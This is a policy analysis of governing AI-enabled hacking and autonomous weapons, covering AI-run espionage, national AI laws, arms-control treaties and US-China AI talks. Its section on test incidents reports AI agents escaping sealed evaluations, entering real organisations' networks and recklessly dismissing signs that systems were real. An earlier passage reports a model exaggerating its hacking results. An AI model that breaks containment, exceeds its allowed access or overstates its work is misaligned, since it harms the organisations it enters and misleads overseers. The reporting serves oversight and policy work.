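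The share of work done by AI drew the most scepticism. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa said the operation looked more like advanced automation under human direction, with people correcting the model's mistakes. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software that gave Claude its tasks, and that building it was the hardest part. The 80 to 90 percent figure is based on the pace and volume of activity, so it doesn't measure who did the difficult work. Klein's other estimate, that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, is more informative, though it is also a company's judgment that outsiders can't check.

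The attribution to China rests on overlaps with known Chinese groups, the choice of targets and evidence that Klein would not disclose. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when it could run a private one unobserved, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Her suggestion is speculation, but a state that wanted to stay hidden would have good reason to avoid a monitored model.

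A year later, the preparation seems to have become easier. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal group that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attackers built their system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions.

### AI agents that entered real systems during tests

Before releasing a model, companies test its hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network. In 2026 four American developers disclosed that models taking such tests had entered the systems of real organisations.

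| Developer | Whose systems | How the model got online | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | It exploited an unknown flaw to leave a sealed test environment | OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Several organisations, in four incidents | A testing contractor had left internet access open | Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July and a fourth later |
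| Meta | One unnamed company | The same contractor's error | A press report, which Meta confirmed on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | The same contractor's error | A press report, which Google confirmed on 18 September |

The contractor was Irregular, which runs security tests for several AI companies. Irregular's spokesperson says in Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) that the Meta case involved the same fault as Anthropic's and no sophisticated hacking. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular told the developers in late July, but the public did not learn of the Google incidents, which happened in May, until mid-September.

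Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two victim organisations the company had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found the incidents by searching the records of about 141,000 test runs, which no victim could have done.

Anthropic then had to revise its explanation. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and in July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss considerable evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

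A company's first account of its own accident may therefore be too favourable, even when the company volunteers it. After the Hugging Face incident, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, called for outside investigators to establish what the agents did and why, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has since agreed to a METR investigation of at least eight weeks, with access to records and staff.

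### A shared reason for rules

Armies have had accidents with automated weapons too. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Iraq, killing both crew members. But such accidents mostly happen in war zones, and armed forces investigate them privately or with their allies. The accidents have given rivals in Geneva little reason to cooperate, because a malfunctioning Russian weapon is mainly a problem for Russia and people nearby.

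An AI agent that escapes a test can reach an organisation in any country in peacetime, including the developer's own. Suppose a Chinese company's model broke into an American electricity supplier during a test. American officials would see an intrusion from China into critical infrastructure, and they couldn't tell from the supplier's network that nobody had ordered it. Both governments would want to avoid that confusion, and neither gains by letting its own agents escape. Both could require developers to seal their test environments and report escapes without giving up a capability.

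Rivals have made promises of this kind before. In 1971, while both were still expanding their arsenals, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war.

The incidents also make it harder for a government to claim ignorance under the UN norm against knowingly letting others use a state's territory for wrongful acts. A government whose companies have publicly described such break-ins knows that more could happen. That knowledge would not make a test accident a breach of the norm, but it would weaken a claim of ignorance if the government had done nothing to prevent another.

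One objection is that a single contractor's error caused most of these cases, so better security practices may be enough. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, and developers want to avoid embarrassment. The OpenAI case is harder to dismiss because the model found its own way out. An August letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urged federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

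A more serious difficulty is that these four developers are all American, so Chinese officials could treat the accidents as an American problem until a Chinese model causes an accident or an American model enters a Chinese network.

### Where company control ends

Users of an open-weight model have no account to ban, and they can remove its filters. Company control therefore limits access only until an open-weight model has similar skills. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models still trail by the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025, a comparable one would appear by February 2027 at the latest, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. In the April announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

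The head start still helps if defenders use it to fix their software. A hospital that installs updates late benefits much less than Apple or Microsoft does.

Other developers may also narrow the gap by copying. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

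Filters on hacking requests only partly protect a model from being copied. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity comes directly from its general skill at understanding and changing complex software. A competitor that trained its own model on thousands of Mythos Preview's answers to ordinary programming questions might therefore gain some of its ability to attack software, without ever asking about an attack. Companies can look for accounts that request unusually many answers, but a determined copier can spread its requests over many accounts.

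Anyone who stole a model's parameters could run it without anyone monitoring its use. Anthropic judged in April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

Governments' own use of these models is the largest gap for an agreement between states. Federal agencies were among the first organisations to regain access to Mythos in June. A company can write limits into a contract, as the dispute with the Pentagon showed, but a government can put pressure on the company, buy from a competitor or build its own model. In China, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese developer could hardly refuse an intelligence service or report what the service was doing.

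### What national law can require

Governments can regulate companies on their own territory without a treaty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The penalty for a first violation of the New York law can reach $1 million. An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day will be the first US state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

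These deadlines apply only if an event counts as an incident. California's law, as enacted in 2025, defines incidents mainly as deaths, injuries, and catastrophes that harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins at Meta's and Google's test targets would probably not have qualified. A law meant to prevent another such accident would have to cover unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, whatever the damage.

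The EU's AI Act reaches further because it applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties also apply to open-weight models. European officials could fine a Chinese developer or order it to withdraw a model, but they could not recall copies already downloaded.

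All these laws regulate developers, not governments' own operations. The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and American states cannot regulate federal intelligence agencies. A government could therefore require strict testing from its companies and still use their models to break into another country's ministry networks.

The American state laws also do not require anyone to warn a foreign victim's government. A developer in California reports an incident to the state's emergency services office, and the state exempts these reports from its public records law. If a model tested in San Francisco entered a hospital network in Brazil, Brazilian officials would have to rely on the developer to tell them voluntarily or detect the intrusion themselves.

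## Treaties adopted without the objecting powers

Governments can take a rule blocked by a veto to a forum where the objector has none. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have considered this for years. In December 2021, after a CCW review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, campaigners pointed to the UN General Assembly and to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, Fortune (2021) reported. Governments wrote both treaties outside the CCW after consensus talks inside it fell short. They also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after a consensus conference failed to agree on it.

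### Landmines

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Governments agreed on the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and more time to comply, and stayed out when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

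Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must stop making, using and transferring anti-personnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their land within ten. They report on their own compliance, and no inspectors check it. Researchers working for campaign groups also compile a yearly account from public information. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes this as civil society's attempt to hold governments to account, and reports that 94 members have destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines.

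The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The best evidence that the treaty influenced outsiders comes from the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that it used banned mines only once, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. It also transferred none until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. But the treaty cannot explain all of this restraint, because the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992.

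Production of these mines also shrank. More than fifty countries once made them, and a few, including Egypt and Israel, stopped without joining the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025) still lists 12 producers outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active.

States outside the mine ban treaty have behaved differently when at war. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used more of them in the past two years. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production. But some of the increase came from Syria, where casualties rose by more than half to 1,602 and many victims were civilians returning home after the war, according to the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties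 hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Five members on Russia's border have left the mine-ban treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. An analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, argued that mines would add little to these countries' defences, so the withdrawals mainly signalled their determination to defend themselves. Their preparations suggest they also want the mines. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, said the country aimed to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to the Counter-IED Report. Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to produce mines, Abramson reports.

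Ukraine, which could not legally withdraw from the mine ban treaty during a war, announced that it was suspending it. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the Biden administration's geographic limits on American use of mines. Lebanon has meanwhile joined the treaty, bringing it to 162 members, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearing charity.

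The five departing states gave six months' notice and accepted criticism from the other members instead of quietly rebuilding their mine stocks. They evidently regarded the ban as binding, but left once they thought they might need mines again.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode at first can kill people later. When the CCW's parties would not agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin, and 94 signed it that December. The treaty has about 110 members, not including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel or Ukraine.

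The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions includes concessions made to get NATO countries to join. Members may fight alongside allies who use cluster munitions. The ban also leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can, among other things, detect and attack a single target. Germany, France and Sweden had anti-tank shells of this kind. The treaty therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safeguard for civilians, which is close to the argument the United States now makes for autonomy.

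The treaty affected some manufacturers in countries that have not joined it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016 and said that the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Singapore's main arms company said in 2015 that it had left the business.

The war in Ukraine reversed some of this too. Russia has used cluster munitions throughout the war, and Ukraine has also used them. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from the decision, but the deliveries went ahead. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. Members have also been slow to keep their promises. MAG (2026) cites an assessment that no member with contaminated land was on track to finish clearing it by the treaty's review conference in September.

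### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty restricts exports of conventional arms but does not ban any weapon. It forbids a state from exporting arms if it knows the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, and requires it to assess the risks before any other export.

On 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text of the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Mexico's delegate suggested adopting it anyway, arguing that the UN had no fixed definition of consensus, but Russia objected. Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

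The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 President Trump renounced the signature. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020. China publishes little about its arms exports, so it is hard to show that joining changed what it sells.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Arms trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the consensus talks fell short | CCW, 1996 | CCW, 2006 | UN conference, March 2013 |
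| First show of support | 122 signatures, 1997 | 94 signatures, 2008 | 154 votes to 3, 2013 |
| Members now | 162 | About 110 | More than 110 |
| Outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, India |

Such a treaty can affect states that never joined it. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court, relying partly on the Arms Trade Treaty, ordered the government to stop sending parts for F-35 fighter aircraft to Israel. The parts belonged to the United States but were in a warehouse in the Netherlands. The Netherlands is a party to the treaty, while the United States and Israel are not. The ruling made supply less convenient but did not stop it, because Israel could still get parts from elsewhere.

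### Taking autonomous weapons out of the CCW

After the November 2026 conference, several campaigners wanted to follow the landmine and cluster munitions precedents immediately, but as of late November no government had opened its own process. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects whether one does to depend on whether the next two years of talks in Geneva produce anything meaningful and, if they do not, whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to move (Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

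Campaigners count 98 states as supporters, slightly more than the 94 that signed the cluster munitions treaty. But they lack a government willing to do what Canada did in 1996 and Norway did after 2006, which is to invite other states, pay for the meetings and accept a dispute with the United States. Austria, which hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024, is a plausible candidate. But Austria and its six partners have just accepted a mandate that runs to 2028. If they left now, Russia could blame them for abandoning the talks, and France and Germany, which have worked for rules inside the CCW, might not follow.

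Transformer published a warning that treating anything less than a ban as failure can hide points on which governments already agree. That risk is a reason for patience, and so is the history of the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters could go to the UN General Assembly within days because the consensus conference had left them a finished text. If the weapons expert group completes a text by 2028 and Russia then refuses to make it binding, supporters could take that text elsewhere, though Russia and the United States would have shaped all of it.

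Support in the General Assembly looks as strong as it did in 2013, with 163 states in favour of the October resolution in its disarmament committee. But the opposition is much more powerful, since the United States and Russia are both opposed. In 2013 the objectors were three isolated governments, and the United States voted yes.

The ICRC cites the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as proof that treaties can ban unacceptable weapons, and urges states to act before autonomous weapons spread. Only the laser ban is a precedent for acting early. Mines and cluster munitions had killed civilians for decades before governments banned them, and the campaigns to ban them relied heavily on evidence of that harm.

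### Why governments became ashamed of landmines

Neither treaty bound countries that had not joined it. Supporters relied on stigma to damage the reputation of any government that used the weapon, even if no law prohibited it. Three features of landmines made this possible.

The public could see what landmines did to their victims. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, met people in Angola who had lost limbs to mines, and photographs of the visit appeared around the world. Civilians still made up 84 percent of recorded mine casualties in 2025, and half of those civilians were children.

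Anti-personnel mines were also easy to distinguish from other weapons, because the treaty defines them by what sets them off and anyone who finds one can recognise it. Their military value was limited, since most armies in the 1990s could slow an advancing enemy by other means.

The last condition was missing for nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning them, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, even though few weapons carry a stronger stigma and their victims in Hiroshima and Nagasaki are well known.

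Autonomous weapons meet these conditions only in part. According to Deen, Hegseth has said that drones account for most of this year's casualties in Ukraine, so armies will not consider them marginal. People steer most of these drones, so it is hard to tell which victims an autonomous weapon killed. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes closest to the landmine model, because it also defines the weapon by what triggers it.

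Few people see the victims of cyber operations. The 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis delayed blood tests across south London, and a hospital trust later said that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. The attack left no wound to photograph, and only a review connected the death to it. Most other harm from cyber operations is lost money, lost data or cancelled appointments. AI changes none of this for the victim, so a campaign against AI-enabled operations in particular would struggle to explain why they are worse than others.

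AI-enabled cyber operations also lack a distinct object to stigmatize. Stigma attaches to something people can name, but the tool used to attack a hospital may be a general-purpose model that the hospital also uses.

Attacks on hospitals pass the test on military value, but espionage does not. Governments that steal secrets are embarrassed mainly by being caught, whereas the public already considers it shameful to disrupt a hospital. Even criminals sometimes respond to that disapproval. In 2021, after a ransomware attack crippled Ireland's health service, the gang responsible handed over the decryption tool without payment, though it still threatened to publish patients' data. Public disapproval would therefore help support a taboo on attacking hospitals, but it would provide very little support for one on AI-enabled hacking.

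### The Pall Mall Process

Commercial spyware resembles the arms trade more than any other part of the cyber world does, because identifiable companies sell branded products. The Israeli company NSO Group, for example, sells Pegasus, which can take over a phone. Journalists and opposition politicians have found it on their phones. Two governments therefore tried a voluntary version of the approach used for landmines, without waiting for the UN.

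Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024, without needing the agreement of other UN members. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in undisclosed software flaws. About 25 states signed the opening declaration, and large technology companies and campaign groups also took part.

In April 2025, at a second conference in Paris, more than twenty governments endorsed a code of practice for states. Under the code, police and intelligence services may still use the tools lawfully, but governments should regulate their own use, control exports, help victims and avoid buying from irresponsible vendors. The last commitment matters most, because governments are the industry's main customers and can change a company's behaviour by buying elsewhere.

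The signatories include Greece and Poland, where spyware on the phones of opposition politicians had caused national scandals. Their support may be a sign of reform or an empty promise, and the code has no inspections that could show which. Russia and China did not sign, nor did Israel, where several of the leading spyware vendors are based. The US State Department said soon after the Paris conference that the United States would sign.

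In 2026 the code is still a voluntary political commitment. The next task for the process is to write guidance, also voluntary, for the companies that sell the tools.

Most of the code probably does not apply to frontier AI models. It concerns products and services offered for breaking into computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell general-purpose models whose terms forbid that use. The code would cover a company that wrapped an open-weight model in software for attacking phones and sold the package to a police force. It probably would not cover a police force that downloaded the model and did the same work itself, because no one would have sold it a product or service for that purpose.

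### Copying each other's export controls

Countries that supply advanced technology have found their own way around a veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members took four years to fix its control on intrusion software, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. The members have agreed on few important new controls since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

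Several of them responded by agreeing on new controls among themselves and writing the same text into their national laws. Spain, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 2024. The United States added its own in September 2024. As an incentive, it lets American companies export many of the listed items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The European Commission followed for the whole EU in September 2025, adding items that some Wassenaar members had blocked.

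The method is quick, and no outsider can stop it, but each government interprets the text for itself and can drop it after an election. Companies in countries that have not adopted the text may sell the same goods. Countries that cannot obtain the technology also have no say in the list, so they have reason to see it as a way of protecting the suppliers' advantage.

A method like this would be better suited than a humanitarian treaty to limiting access to cyber-capable AI, because very few countries have companies that make the strongest models. It would not limit access to Chinese open-weight models.

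### Who would be bound

The main objection to all these routes is that a rule without the leading cyber powers binds only the states that matter least. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for landmines or the arms trade. Italy, one of the largest exporters of mines in the 1980s, joined the landmine treaty, as did France, Britain and South Africa, so the ban closed factories. Germany and France, which are among the world's largest arms exporters, belong to the Arms Trade Treaty. But if a hundred governments agreed to limit AI-enabled cyber operations and the United States and China stayed out, the agreement would not cover the companies with the best models or the two intelligence services most likely to use them.

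Supporters reply that outsiders still need customers, investors and allies. Textron gave up a legal product because it could not sell it. A cyber example is NSO Group, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in November 2021, cutting it off from much American technology without any treaty. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped its attempt to buy NSO's hacking tools after the White House objected. But the pressure did not last, and in 2025 a group of American investors bought NSO.

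American AI developers are vulnerable to this kind of pressure because they want to sell in Europe and Asia. Governments of several large markets could together make access depend on how a company tests its models and who may use them, as the EU has begun to do. Chinese developers who release their models for free have less to lose, although those who also sell cloud services abroad would lose some business.

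The reply fails for governments' own operations. An intelligence service has no customers to lose and can run a model on its own computers. If investigators identify it, as they identified Russian military intelligence after NotPetya, it can deny everything and carry on. That attack led to sanctions on Russia and criminal charges against its officers, but Russian hackers were attacking Ukrainian networks again in 2022.

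## What the United States and China have agreed between themselves

An alternative to a treaty without the leading powers is a deal between only the United States and China. Russia would have no veto, and only two delegations would have to agree on the wording. The two countries made such a deal on hacking in September 2015, and in 2026 they opened a new round of talks on AI.

### The 2015 promise

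American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole designs, prices and negotiating plans from American companies and gave them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014, prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In the summer of 2015, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms that had profited from the thefts. Before his visit to Washington that September, Xi Jinping sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to settle the matter.

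The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records that the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets and confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to answer each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity. They set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year, and a hotline for disputes over those requests.

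The promise covered only the theft of commercial secrets, and only when the thief meant to help a business. It did not cover disruption or an intruder waiting inside a power company's network, and stealing the American personnel records would not have broken it. A stolen jet engine design might interest both an air force and a state-owned manufacturer, so investigators who found it in China would still have to learn who had asked for it to know whether the theft broke the promise.

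Neither government admitted to the kind of spying it agreed to give up. The United States had long maintained that it spied for national security and not to help particular companies, so it lost nothing by agreeing. Xi denied that China stole commercial secrets, and the agreement did not require him to admit otherwise.

### Whether China kept it

Early evidence of compliance was mixed. Within a month of the accord, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had since tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies. The first attempt came the day after the White House announced the accord.

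The best-known figures come from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by another American security company, FireEye. FireEye counted the networks broken into each month by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the American government, and treated the accord as one event in a longer change. After the accord, FireEye also saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

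FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. If the hackers became more careful, its count would fall even if they stole as much as before. There is some reason to suspect they did become more careful, because the people American prosecutors charged in later cases often worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, rather than the army units that companies had exposed. The figures also covered intrusions in general, while the accord banned only those meant to help businesses.

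In October 2017 the first Trump administration and China reaffirmed the promise. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the accord allowed. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with working for the ministry in a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave the hackers a way into the clients' networks. According to the indictment, the campaign began by 2014, so it would have continued through the signing of the accord. China denied the accusations. The United States had a motive to make them because it was in a trade war with China, but Britain and other allies supported them.

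The accord probably contributed to a temporary fall in the most visible kind of theft. It worked for a time without inspections because companies could look for intruders in their own networks and the United States had a specific punishment ready. American officials could accuse China of a breach in 2018 because the accord's narrow wording made clear what counted as one.

The threat of sanctions would carry less weight today. China restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that many manufacturers need, in response to American tariffs in 2025, and the two governments are observing a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. An American president who imposed sanctions over a cyber operation would risk ending the truce and losing access to Chinese rare earths.

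### From Beijing to Washington

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese officials had met about AI once, in Geneva in May 2024, and had issued no joint statement. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks. Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details. Stan (2026) took the harshest view in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, pointing out that nobody had signed anything in May.

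The first session took place in September, around a meeting in New York between Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the session on 24 September, and that Bessent said the Americans had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. That day, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside Trump at the White House, called for AI to develop "always under human control".

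The two governments described the outcome of that summit in separate statements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with its next meeting by November. The White House also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement included a memorandum, still to be signed, on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026). Both governments confirmed the incident channel.

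The channel is the firmest result of the 2026 talks, because the two governments' statements match. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each government would have to tell the other. If only serious damage counted, most of the break-ins during tests at American AI companies would not qualify. The channel also connects governments, while companies hold the information, so Washington could pass on only what a developer had told it.

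### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

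Bessent gave more detail on CNBC the next day, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He described the understanding in three ways that are not equivalent: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

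Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A strict version could require a person to approve each strike by a radar-hunting munition. Under a looser version, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets, since a human had been involved in launching it. The looser version would restrict armies little, because few would launch a major operation without a human order.

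The Chinese account differs again. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions, guardrails or the incident channel.

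| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents | The same dialogue and channel, and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and a human involved in major military operations | More coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

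The United States and China have shown that they can issue matching statements on this subject. In November 2024, after Joe Biden met Xi in Lima, both governments announced that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrow, but each side could quote the other's words back to it. The Shenzhen understanding covers more military activity, but it rests mainly on interviews given by Treasury Secretary Bessent, who does not run the Pentagon.

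### Would any of this cover cyber operations?

None of the reported terms mentions cyber operations, though the incident channel comes closest to covering them. An AI agent that escaped a test and entered a foreign electricity company's network would fit Bessent's description of an AI incident affecting national security. A deliberate intrusion by an intelligence service using AI might fit it too, but no service would report its own operation, so in practice the channel would cover accidents and perhaps crimes.

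The understanding on human involvement would do even less to limit AI-enabled hacking. It concerns military decisions, and intelligence agencies do much of the hacking for states. The National Security Agency belongs to the US Defense Department, while China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian body, so the same intrusion might count as military if the NSA carried it out but not if the ministry did. Even if the understanding were read to cover intelligence agencies, it would have allowed the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude, because people approved the main steps.

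American officials connect AI with hacking when they talk about China. In the CNBC interview, Bessent called Chinese AI models that attackers use "dangerous" and argued that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. That defence relies on American technology and requires no promise from China.

### The same week in Geneva

The Shenzhen meeting took place on the Thursday of the CCW's Review Conference. Bessent described the understanding on Friday, and early on Saturday the CCW's parties settled for a mandate that did not commit them to negotiating a treaty.

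The coincidence makes it harder to argue that the United States objects to human involvement in principle, but it had already accepted a requirement of human judgement and control in September, when the weapons expert group adopted its report. In Geneva the United States resisted a legally binding text, and the Shenzhen understanding is not binding and, as far as the two governments' accounts show, was not written down.

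The understanding Trump and Xi reached in an hour was more limited than what 128 governments had failed to agree on in thirteen years of talks in Geneva. The Geneva delegates were trying to start work on a law that would specify who had to control what, and Trump and Xi left those questions open. Russia also had no part in the understanding.

The United States and China could clarify what they meant when the weapons expert group meets again in March 2027. If both want a human involved in major military operations, they could propose a sentence saying so for the group's text.

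### Why sceptics expect little

In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University accepts that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but says aggressive joint action is very difficult because of the value each places on AI in global competition. Each government also tends to blame the other. Around the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that Chinese commentators saw American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race.

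Chips are the hardest dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms can rent. Roytburg writes that loosening such controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. If Beijing makes access to chips a condition of cooperating on safety, the talks will stall whenever Washington adds a restriction. If it doesn't, Chinese officials have to explain at home why they are helping to manage a technology that the Americans are trying to deny them. The consultant George Chen, quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), considers farm trade a much easier place to start.

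Hotlines have also failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. China sometimes breaks off contact to show displeasure, so a hotline may be less reliable during a crisis.

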